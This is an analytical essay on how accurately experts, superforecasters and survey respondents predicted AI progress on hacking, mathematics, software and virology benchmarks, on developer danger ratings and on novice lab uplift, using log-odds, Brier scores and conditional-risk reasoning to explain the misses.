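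Epoch AI reports that 73% of the 421 respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those with experience had five years or less. Nine in ten respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the consequences would be extremely bad. Where these respondents underestimated AI, a more typical group would probably have underestimated it by more.

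### The miss on Cybench

The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, the set of 40 tasks from hacking contests. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. The organisers told respondents that the best AI score was 35%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the survey, points out that Anthropic ran only 39 of the tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. With the missing task included, the score would have been either 80% or 82.5%.

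Respondents expected a rise of 27 percentage points and the actual rise was 47. But percentage points are an awkward unit for progress, because a score cannot go above 100%. A model that improves from 50% to 56% gets rid of about an eighth of its failures, while one that improves from 88% to 94% gets rid of half of them. Log-odds allow for this. The odds are the share of tasks a model solves divided by the share it fails, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

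log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The rise from 50% to 56% is worth 0.24 on this scale, and the rise from 88% to 94% is worth 0.76. For Cybench the figures are:

- Start: ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62
- Median forecast: ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49
- Result: ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52

The forecast gain was therefore 1.11 and the actual gain 2.14, so respondents foresaw about half of the progress. They expected the odds to triple during the year, but the odds rose almost ninefold, or nearly two triplings.

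Planners may find the error more useful when it is measured in time. If log-odds had risen steadily at the pace respondents forecast, AI would have reached 82% in about December 2026, some eleven months later than it did. That is a large error for a one-year forecast, though far smaller than the virology survey's error of more than five years.

Some of the miss was the organisers' fault, because they gave respondents a wrong starting figure when OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45%. If respondents had known this and still expected a gain of 1.11, their median would have been about 71%. On that assumption, the wrong figure explains roughly two-fifths of the miss. The assumption may not hold, because people who see a higher score may expect less further progress.

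### The other four tests

The same calculation works for three of the other tests. RE-Bench is the exception, because its scores are not percentages and can exceed 1.

| Test | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
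| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – | – |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. For FrontierMath this was partly luck, because o3's jump from 2% to 24% was announced while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors happened to offset each other in the combined median, which would have been much less accurate with a different mix of early and late respondents.

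The starting and final scores on FrontierMath also came from different testers. OpenAI measured the starting 24%, and Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%. Anyone scoring a forecast of progress should use one tester's results throughout if they can.

Survey respondents forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also overshot, forecasting 85% by the middle of 2025 when the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The size of the survey's overshoot depends on the highest score a model could have achieved. Epoch AI thinks that 5% to 10% of the problems are probably faulty. If the real maximum is 90% and log-odds are measured against it, the forecast gain was almost twice the actual gain. Measured against 100%, it was less than one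 and a half times the actual gain. Log-odds are sensitive to the assumed maximum near the top of the scale, so it is worth checking for faulty questions before drawing conclusions from a miss there.

People who expected fast progress in general did not forecast these tests better. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored slightly lower than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Staff of the AI Futures Project, who tend to expect rapid progress, did particularly well on Cybench, but the ones Epoch AI names did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. If the organisers had chosen three hacking tests and no software test, the people who expected fast progress would probably have scored higher than the others.

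Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Fewer than half did. These ranges contained the result 70% of the time on Cybench, 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 81% across all five tests. Because the 684 ranges concern only five outcomes, the overall figure's closeness to 80% is weak evidence that respondents judged their uncertainty well. If one more test had turned out like Cybench, the figure would have been lower even though the respondents' skill was the same.

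### Three danger ratings

OpenAI's old framework rated each kind of danger as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a higher rating, measured before safeguards, by the end of 2025.

| Danger | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to Medium | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Happened | 0.49 |
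| Autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Happened | 0.12 |

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The three medians get

[(0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²] / 3 = 0.26

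which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The weapons question contributes nearly two-thirds of the total, because squaring makes large errors count heavily. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that people can expect their best score by giving the probability they really believe. A rule that only counted how often people were on the right side of 50% would not distinguish between 55% and 95%.

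Three questions are very weak evidence, though. If the medians had been exactly the right probabilities and the three outcomes had been independent, all three rises would still have happened 12% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have an expected Brier score of 0.23, only about 0.02 better on average than answering 50% every time. It would take roughly 150 independent questions like these before one could expect to distinguish that advantage clearly from luck.

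The score also depends on the organisers' decision to count the weapons question. If they had voided it, as they first planned, the other two medians would have scored 0.14, which looks respectable.

Comparing 0.26 with scores from other tournaments is risky too. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives 0.146 for combined forecasts by superforecasters and 0.195 for those by regular forecasters. Some tournaments use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so doubles the score. The questions may also have been easier. When most questions are about unlikely events, a forecaster can score well by answering 5% to all of them.

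A year-end score also doesn't account for how early an event came. OpenAI's models reached the Medium ratings for hacking and autonomy before the company changed its framework in mid-April. Someone who gave a 60% or 65% chance for the whole year, with the same chance each month, would have given each rating only about a one in four chance of being reached by then. The Brier score therefore overstates how helpful those forecasts were to a defender who needed to be ready by spring.

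### What a High rating measures

Under the old definition, a model rated High for weapons could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough help to create a known one. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This does not mean OpenAI had shown that a model could do so when it assigned the higher rating.

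A developer may rate a model High as a precaution because it cannot rule out the dangerous ability. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, as High for biology and chemistry. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a model will have the ability, in which case the developer will certainly rate it High, and a 25% chance of a precautionary High rating if it does not. The forecaster should give the rating a probability of 40%:

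0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

Half of that 40% comes from the developer's caution, so when the developer announces the rating, the forecaster should put the chance that the model has the ability at 50%. A respondent who answered 30% in the survey may have been wrong about biology, about OpenAI's willingness to publish an alarming rating, or about how careful OpenAI would be.

Epoch AI thinks that respondents mainly underestimated how much models would help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. That may be right, but the developer's rating is weak evidence for it. In Active Site's trial, novices with models from mid-2025 did no better on the three core tasks than novices with only the internet. The trial did not include GPT-5.2, so it doesn't show whether Epoch AI is right. Organisers could learn more by asking separately whether the developer will rate a model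 High and whether the developer will report positive evidence that the model has the ability.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected an older set of forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those were about AI milestones in mathematics and language. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

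| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

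The Brier formula is unsuitable for these figures because the scores in the first three rows are the actual results, not thresholds fixed in advance. If the percentages are the chances of progress at least this fast, a good forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because results should be above expectations as often as below. Over four independent questions, a good forecaster would by chance average as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25 times, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand. Those odds overstate the evidence, because better language models helped with all four questions, which are therefore far from independent. Even so, both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

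Superforecasters were the most accurate group in forecasting the results of Active Site's trial. Their forecasts were lower than the experts' both times, which made them more accurate when few novices succeeded and less accurate when models improved quickly. These results give little reason to prefer either group for questions about AI in general. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons.

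Any survey should have to meet the standard set by two simple formulas in the tournament, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat them. The institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still showed no sign of beating the trend formula. The 2025 survey's medians were at least much better than predicting no change. On Cybench, the median missed by 20 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 47. Whoever commissions a survey can record both simple forecasts at the start with little effort and score them alongside the participants' forecasts.

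### Time horizons in 2026

The institute's more recent panel has also underestimated AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

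Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

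Hours have no upper limit, so log-odds don't apply to them, but one can count doublings instead. The experts' median implied 1.2 doublings by the end of December, and METR reported just over one within three weeks of the survey's opening. Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April, so panellists were partly forecasting the measurement of a model that already existed. The question stays open until the end of the year, but the answer cannot be lower than 3.1 hours unless METR corrects its figure.

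Doublings are a reasonable unit for scoring the panel's forecasts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, and the panel's forecasts lie outside it.

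ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 3.1 hours might really be anything from 1.3 to 7.1. The panel's question resolves on METR's published figure, so this uncertainty does not affect the resolution, but it affects what the figure means for a defender. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also listed some models without a measurement, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

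Scoring a forecast before its deadline can also mislead. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The new guess may prove right, and Cotra had other reasons for it, such as agents that had written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. But the Opus 4.6 estimate was weak evidence by itself, because the lower end of its interval was barely above the 4 hours 49 minutes estimated for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5. The year-end figure may not show which forecast was closer, either. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with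 its existing tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote in November that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. One of its questions was how quickly time horizons would be doubling as of 31 December. The answer should be less sensitive to method than a forecast in hours, because ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however one treated the human completion times. In Manifold's prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave slightly better than even odds to a doubling time under four months. At four months, the panel's April starting point of 1.5 hours would grow to about 6.4 hours by the end of December, nearly twice the experts'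 median.

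## Finding out why forecasts missed

Most of the forecasts that got dates or test scores wrong underestimated how fast AI would improve. Some of this pattern would appear even if forecasters had no bias toward caution, because only certain kinds of error can be detected by the end of 2026.

### Which errors could show up by now

If AI reaches a milestone in 2025 that was forecast for 2030, the forecast was too late. But no one can show that a 2030 forecast was too early until 2031. Statisticians call this censoring, because some outcomes can't be observed yet. Suppose an unbiased forecaster names 2030 for 100 milestones, and AI reaches about nine of them each year from 2025 to 2035. By the end of 2026, AI has reached 18, and the forecasts for all of them were too late. None of the other 82 forecasts can be shown to be too early yet.

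A better check is whether more milestones arrived early than the forecasters' own probabilities allowed for. The virology survey covered thirteen AI capabilities. If each had a 5% chance of arriving by the time someone checked, independently of the others, the chance that two or more had arrived would be

1 − 0.95¹³ − 13 × 0.05 × 0.95¹² = 0.14

or 14%. With a 2% chance each, it would be 3%.

Those percentages are close to what the respondents' dates imply. The summary of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, gives median dates, mostly between 2030 and 2040, but not the probability of each capability arriving by mid-2025. A respondent who gave even odds of a capability arriving by the start of 2031, and assumed the same chance each month, would have put the chance of it arriving by July 2025 at about 6%. Even odds by the start of 2040 would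 imply about 2%.

The researchers had confirmed that one of the thirteen capabilities arrived early and thought a second early arrival likely. If each capability had a 5% chance of arriving early, the chance of at least one doing so would be 49%. At 2% each, it would be 23%. The confirmed result is therefore not much evidence of a general bias, though a second would make the case a good deal stronger. The researchers did not check all thirteen, and some, such as enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, would need a long trial. If they had picked two at random, the chance of finding that both had arrived early would have been 1 in 400 at 5% each. However, people tend to check the capabilities that look closest, so the true figure is probably between 1 in 400 and 14%, which is the chance of at least two early arrivals among all thirteen.

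The milestones are also correlated. A better model helps with many of them at once, and an AI that enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza also passes the milestone for enabling a tenth of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of unusually fast progress, in which case each milestone has a 32% chance of arriving early, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. Each milestone's overall chance is still 5%. Compared with independent milestones, the chance of two or more early arrivals falls only from 14% to 12%, but the chance of five or more rises from about 0.03% to 4%. If all thirteen always arrived together, the chance of two or more early arrivals would be 5%. Five early arrivals may therefore reflect a single surprise about AI progress, and counting them as five separate errors would exaggerate the evidence.

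The date of the check also matters. Under the same assumptions, each milestone has an 8% to 20% chance of having arrived by early December 2026, and the chance that at least two of the thirteen have arrived is between 28% and 77%. Someone who learned today that AI had passed two of them, without knowing when, would therefore have almost no reason to suspect bias.

Questions with a fixed deadline avoid censoring once the deadline has passed, because forecasts can then prove too high or too low. The 2025 AI Digest survey and the forecasts of Active Site's trial used such questions. In the 2022 tournament, forecasts of test scores could also have missed in either direction, but forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad could not. Participants had named the year in which AI would win gold, and the Forecasting Research Institute could settle the question by 2025 only because AI had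 already done so. Without that question, the average probability given to the AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for experts, which is still low. Censoring therefore weakens the case that forecasters underestimated test scores but doesn't eliminate it, and it cannot explain why people expected too much of novices in the laboratory.

### Out-of-date knowledge of the models

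Forecasters who underestimate current models will predict too late a date for a milestone, even if they are right about the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute favours this explanation of the virology result and presents the result under the heading that experts are underestimating current capabilities.

Keeping up with the research might not have helped. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published evidence in December 2024, the month the virology survey opened. They found four studies of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. The newest model named in any of them was Claude 3, which was nine months old, and other studies had used GPT-4 or its predecessor. A biologist who had read everything in print would have known little about o1, which came out that same month.

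But people also underestimate progress when they have recent figures. The wrong starting score explains perhaps two-fifths of the miss on Cybench. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The organisers gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, parts of which were months old. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that starting from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, and applying the highest growth rate respondents commonly mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from 55% when o3 had already scored about 72%, yet the median forecast was too high.

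Organisers could measure the effect by asking respondents to estimate today's best score before they forecast next year's. If a virologist thinks the best model scores 15% when it scores 35%, and forecasts a sensible improvement on 15%, the error comes from the starting point. A forecast that is too low even though the virologist knows the current score must have another cause.

### Trends that people did not extend

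Forecasters may know the current score and the recent trend but not expect the trend to continue. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found this to be one of two main causes of the miss. Respondents often wrote that the tasks seemed very hard instead of projecting earlier scores forward. "Very hard" is difficult to turn into a number, and AI had been solving hard tasks for years.

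The answers on RE-Bench, the machine-learning test, suggest that extending a trend works better. Respondents who relied on past rates of improvement mostly forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result was 1.13. Those who forecast below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their own answer a naive guess. Some others forecast more than 1.82, the highest possible score according to information supplied with the survey.

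The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 may have made the same mistake. The median expert expected 1.2 doublings of the 80% time horizon between April and December, but did not expect it to reach 8 hours, only another 1.2 doublings, until 2030. These answers imply that progress will become about five times slower after December. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the medians from two questions need not describe any one person's view. But many people seem to extend a trend for only a few months.

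Forecasts that extend a trend can still miss, because the trend can speed up. Clark (2026) reports in issue 452 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of hacking tasks AI can do has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. Over two years, task length would grow fivefold at the slower rate and eighteenfold at the faster one. In the revenue question, many respondents extended past growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times.

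Extrapolating the existing trend on the day of the survey, and recording the result, can later show whether forecasters ignored the trend or the trend changed. If the extrapolation was accurate and the forecasters were not, they should have relied more on the trend. If both were too low, progress accelerated.

### Sudden gains

A new training method that nobody outside a few companies could have foreseen might cause an acceleration. The clearest candidate is training models to reason at length before answering, which produced o1 and o3. In hacking, AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both its old trend and its new one. AISI says it is unclear whether a faster trend has begun.

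The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, disagrees. It accepts that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, but argues that the newest models remain on the long-term trend. Its members have an interest in presenting progress as orderly and manageable. The two positions are closer than they seem, because whether a model is "on trend" depends on when the trend line starts and which tasks it covers.

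Steady improvement can also look sudden when a task has many steps. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to write a working exploit. A model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in nine (0.8¹⁰). The success rate per step has risen by 60%, but working exploits have become about 110 times as common. Something like this may explain the jump from two Firefox exploits to 181. Testers could find out by recording how many steps each model completes. If that number also jumps from one model to the next, the gain really was sudden.

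The virology miss can be explained without a sudden gain in capability. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test had been rising since 2022, and a model had beaten the median virologist a year before the survey closed. Some of the progress also came without training models to reason. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had not trained to reason, scored almost ten percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

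### What people thought developers would publish

The other main cause that Epoch AI found in the Cybench answers was that many respondents expected developers not to report high scores. They thought a high score on a hacking test would bring a developer unwelcome attention. They were therefore forecasting the best published score, which they expected to be lower than the best score developers had actually achieved.

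Allowing for the chance that developers publish nothing better than the old score can lower a forecast a great deal. Suppose a respondent puts that chance at 40%. Half of the respondent's probability has to lie below the median, and the chance of no better published score already accounts for 40 of those 50 percentage points. Only 10 of the remaining 60 points can lie below the median, so the respondent thinks that if developers do publish a better score, there is only a one-in-six chance it will fall short of the median. A forecast of 62% could come from someone who privately expected a score near 80%.

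Similar reasoning raised forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents pointed out that developers tune their models for this test and that Anthropic often puts it first in its announcements. Others argued that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%, since models have between them solved 87% of the problems. It suggests that the small miss may be due to chance.

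Respondents' expectation that developers would stay silent cannot explain the virology forecast, because the researchers who ran the survey did the comparison themselves. It explains at most a small part of the miss on OpenAI's danger rating for biological and other weapons. As Epoch AI points out, respondents had the same reason to expect silence about hacking and autonomy, where their medians were twice as high. To separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about disclosure, organisers can ask one question about the best score an independent tester would find and another about the best score developers will publish.

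Respondents' written reasons suggest that some also made a simpler error in forecasting the weapons rating, by focusing on the harder of two ways a model could be rated High. Many argued that models would struggle to develop truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but a model could also earn the rating by helping novices. A respondent who thought mainly about new threats would have given too low a probability even with a perfect understanding of the models.

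Written reasons are limited evidence, though. Only a small minority of the 421 respondents gave any, and they may have thought harder than the rest. Of the 33 explanations for the revenue forecasts, 22 were too vague for Epoch AI to tell whether the writer understood which measure of revenue the question used. People may also choose a number by feel and then write down a reason that sounds respectable.

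### Tests, practice and hands-on skill

The forecasts about Active Site's trial were too high, so they need a different explanation. Forecasters may have taken test results as a measure of practical ability. The institute surveyed them after Active Site approached it in August 2025, and by then they could have read that o3 had matched the best virologists. TIME's headline placed that result "in the lab", though the models had only answered written questions. Active Site compares such tests to memorising a driver's manual, which does not necessarily predict how well someone will drive.

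A forecaster who relied on earlier trials instead of test scores would have been more accurate than the median forecast. Peppin and colleagues describe two studies, with 45 and 100 participants, that compared people using AI with people using only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. The participants used older models and wrote plans instead of doing lab work, but the best guess from past trials was still that AI would make no clear difference.

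Forecasters may also have misjudged how hard the laboratory work is for a beginner. That would explain why their forecasts were also wrong for the group that had only the internet and no AI. One way to estimate how much this mattered is to keep each forecaster group's view of how much AI would multiply success, but replace its forecast for the internet-only group with the actual success rate of 6.6%.

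| Forecasters | Median forecast with AI | Expected effect of AI | Forecast with the right starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | × 2 | 13% |
| Virologists | 40% | × 1.3 | 9% |
| All respondents | 27% | × 2.25 | 15% |
| Result | 5.2% | × 0.79 | – |

The groups seem to have been wrong for different reasons. Virologists expected only a modest benefit from AI, and nine-tenths of their error came from misjudging how often beginners would succeed without it. Superforecasters were nearly right about that rate, and most of their error came from expecting AI to double it. These calculations are rough because the 6.6% figure rests on five successes and the trial could not rule out a doubling.

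It is odd that virologists overrate beginners, since specialists often stress how much practice their work takes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* calls the barriers formidable and cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from the similar premise that untrained people in biology often lack skill more than knowledge. It reports a pilot study in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no experience of such work had to put new DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get them to produce a small protein. Perhaps virologists believe that making a dangerous virus takes practice, but that any student can learn to grow cells and join DNA in a few weeks. They may also have forgotten how often their own first attempts failed.

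In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue, like Jia and colleagues, that the need for hands-on skill protects people less than many specialists assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at difficult practical work, but not how many would, because people who try and give up rarely become case studies. Making explosives is also different from working with viruses. A 5% success rate in eight weeks is consistent with the virologists having been far too optimistic, but also with Brent and McKelvey's worry, since one capable person may be enough.

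Repeating Active Site's trial with a third group could show whether novices failed because of bad advice or because they lacked hands-on skill. The third group would get complete instructions written by a specialist. If its members failed about as often as those in the other two groups, hands-on skill would be the obstacle, and better models would help little unless they could also teach it. If most of them succeeded, the novices in the original trial had mainly lacked good advice, which newer models might provide.

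### Slow progress or a misjudged link

There are two broader views of why the forecasts missed. One is that forecasters are biased towards expecting slow progress in AI. The other is that they misjudge how performance on tests relates to what people can do in practice.

Forecasters underestimated AI's scores on mathematics, language, virology and hacking tests, over periods of one to three years and in surveys of very different people. This supports the view that people underestimate how fast AI will progress. Forecasters also tend to revise upwards. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts on the institute's panel raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The direction of an unbiased forecaster's next revision is unpredictable, so a long run of upward revisions would be good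 evidence of bias, but a single one isn't. Individual changes in this survey were also mixed, with 15% of participants moving up by more than a point and 11% moving down by as much.

This bias, if it exists, seems specific to AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. If the experts generally underestimated new technology, they would have been too pessimistic about these technologies too.

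Expecting slow progress also doesn't explain the forecasts for the novice trial. People who underestimate AI should underestimate how much it helps, but these forecasters overestimated it. The virologists may have underestimated the models but underestimated the difficulty of laboratory work even more. That explanation doesn't fit the superforecasters, whose forecast for novices without AI was close to correct.

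One mistaken belief about how tests relate to practice can explain both errors. Suppose a biologist thinks that doing well on a virology test is much the same as being useful in a laboratory. In early 2025, the biologist knows that language models are of little use in the laboratory, and so predicts that they will take years to match virologists on a test, which is too late. Later that year, the biologist reads that AI has matched virologists on the test, concludes that it must now be very useful to novices, and so makes a forecast of its benefit to them that is too high.

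The virology survey provides some support for this account. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the written test, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. An AI that let half of untrained people make a live virus would surely be more alarming than one that answered questions well. Respondents may have reasoned that a model able to match virologists would help skilled attackers too, but many seem to have taken the score as a sign of broad practical ability. Epoch AI may have made a similar inference when it wrote that a 2025 study, apparently this one, found experts drastically underestimating uplift, since the researchers had measured only a test score.

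Anthropic writes that a quiz is not enough to judge how much AI adds to biological risk. Scale AI, whose researchers helped run a study of novices working at a computer, concludes that a model's capability does not determine risk by itself.

A misjudged link cannot be the whole explanation either. Forecasters also underestimated AI on mathematics tests, where there is no laboratory work to confuse with the test. Different people answered the virology and novice surveys, so nobody has shown that any individual held the belief described above. Forecasters also don't always misjudge the link in the same direction. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were fairly accurate on most tests but expected about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, so practical value grew faster than they thought.

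The record so far fits two separate mistakes better than one. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and they overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory, or how much AI would help them there. Computer security would be a good place to check this, because an exploit that works in a realistic test will often work elsewhere, and it requires no laboratory skill. Forecasts of what hackers can do with AI should be too low if forecasters are simply biased towards slow progress, and too high if they read too much into test scores.

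Trials that could show why forecasts missed have begun. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for RAND of how much AI helps human participants with such attacks. Before a trial like this reports its results, organisers could ask one group of people for three forecasts: the model's score on a hacking test, the success rate of participants who use the model, and the success rate they would expect if they knew the score. An error in the first forecast would show that they had misjudged AI progress. If the third was wrong even with the correct score, they had misjudged what the score means in practice.

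## Revising risk estimates once a milestone is reached

In July 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. The researchers had already found that AI matched such a team, so the experts' answers suggested the risk was 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later asked a second group about a similar outcome, the median estimate was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the group learned how few novices had succeeded in Active Site's trial.

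### What the experts' answers implied

Let p be the chance that AI reaches the milestone and r the yearly risk if it doesn't. By the formula for combining conditional forecasts, the experts' figures require

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

If p is 10%, the first term is 0.15%. The second must be the remaining 0.15%, so r is 0.15% / 0.9, or about 0.17%.

The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had reached the milestone by early 2026, and 10% is a fair guess at how likely they thought this was. Someone who gave even odds of it happening by the start of 2031, with the same chance each month, would have put the chance by the end of March 2026 at about 13%. Even odds by the start of 2040 would imply about 6%. Respondents cannot have put the chance above 20%, because the first term alone would then exceed 0.3%.

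Once AI has reached the milestone, p is 1 and the estimate should be 1.5%. A planner who stays at 0.3% is still giving most of the weight to a case that has been ruled out. If early 2026 had passed without AI reaching the milestone, the estimate should have fallen to 0.17%. Before the outcome is known, the two possible revisions balance, because a 10% chance of a rise of 1.2 percentage points offsets a 90% chance of a fall of 0.13 percentage points. Forecasters who lower their estimates whenever a milestone isn't reached, but don't raise them when one is, will therefore end up with estimates that are too low.

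*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure how much a forecaster should expect to learn from a question. The method multiplies the size of each possible revision by its probability, adds the results, and expresses the total as a share of the forecaster's uncertainty about the final outcome. Eight superforecasters rated events that might change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. The most informative event scored 6.3% and the next 3.6%. By the same formula, with p at 10%, the virology milestone scores about 7.5%. The comparison is loose because the final outcomes differ, but a question with that score is well worth checking, and the answer should have moved people's estimates noticeably.

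### Why the later estimate stayed at 0.3%

The later question counted any human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage in 2028. This definition was broader than the earlier one, so the change should have raised the estimate, which makes the result harder to explain.

Timing doesn't help either, because AI passed the test about a year earlier than the survey had asked respondents to assume, and so had longer to improve before 2028.

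The respondents were different people, and they disagreed widely. In the later survey, a quarter of the 77 answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, a 200-fold range. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the surveys. If half of all such people would have answered 1.5% or more, fewer than one in 10,000 random samples of 77 would contain so few answers that high.

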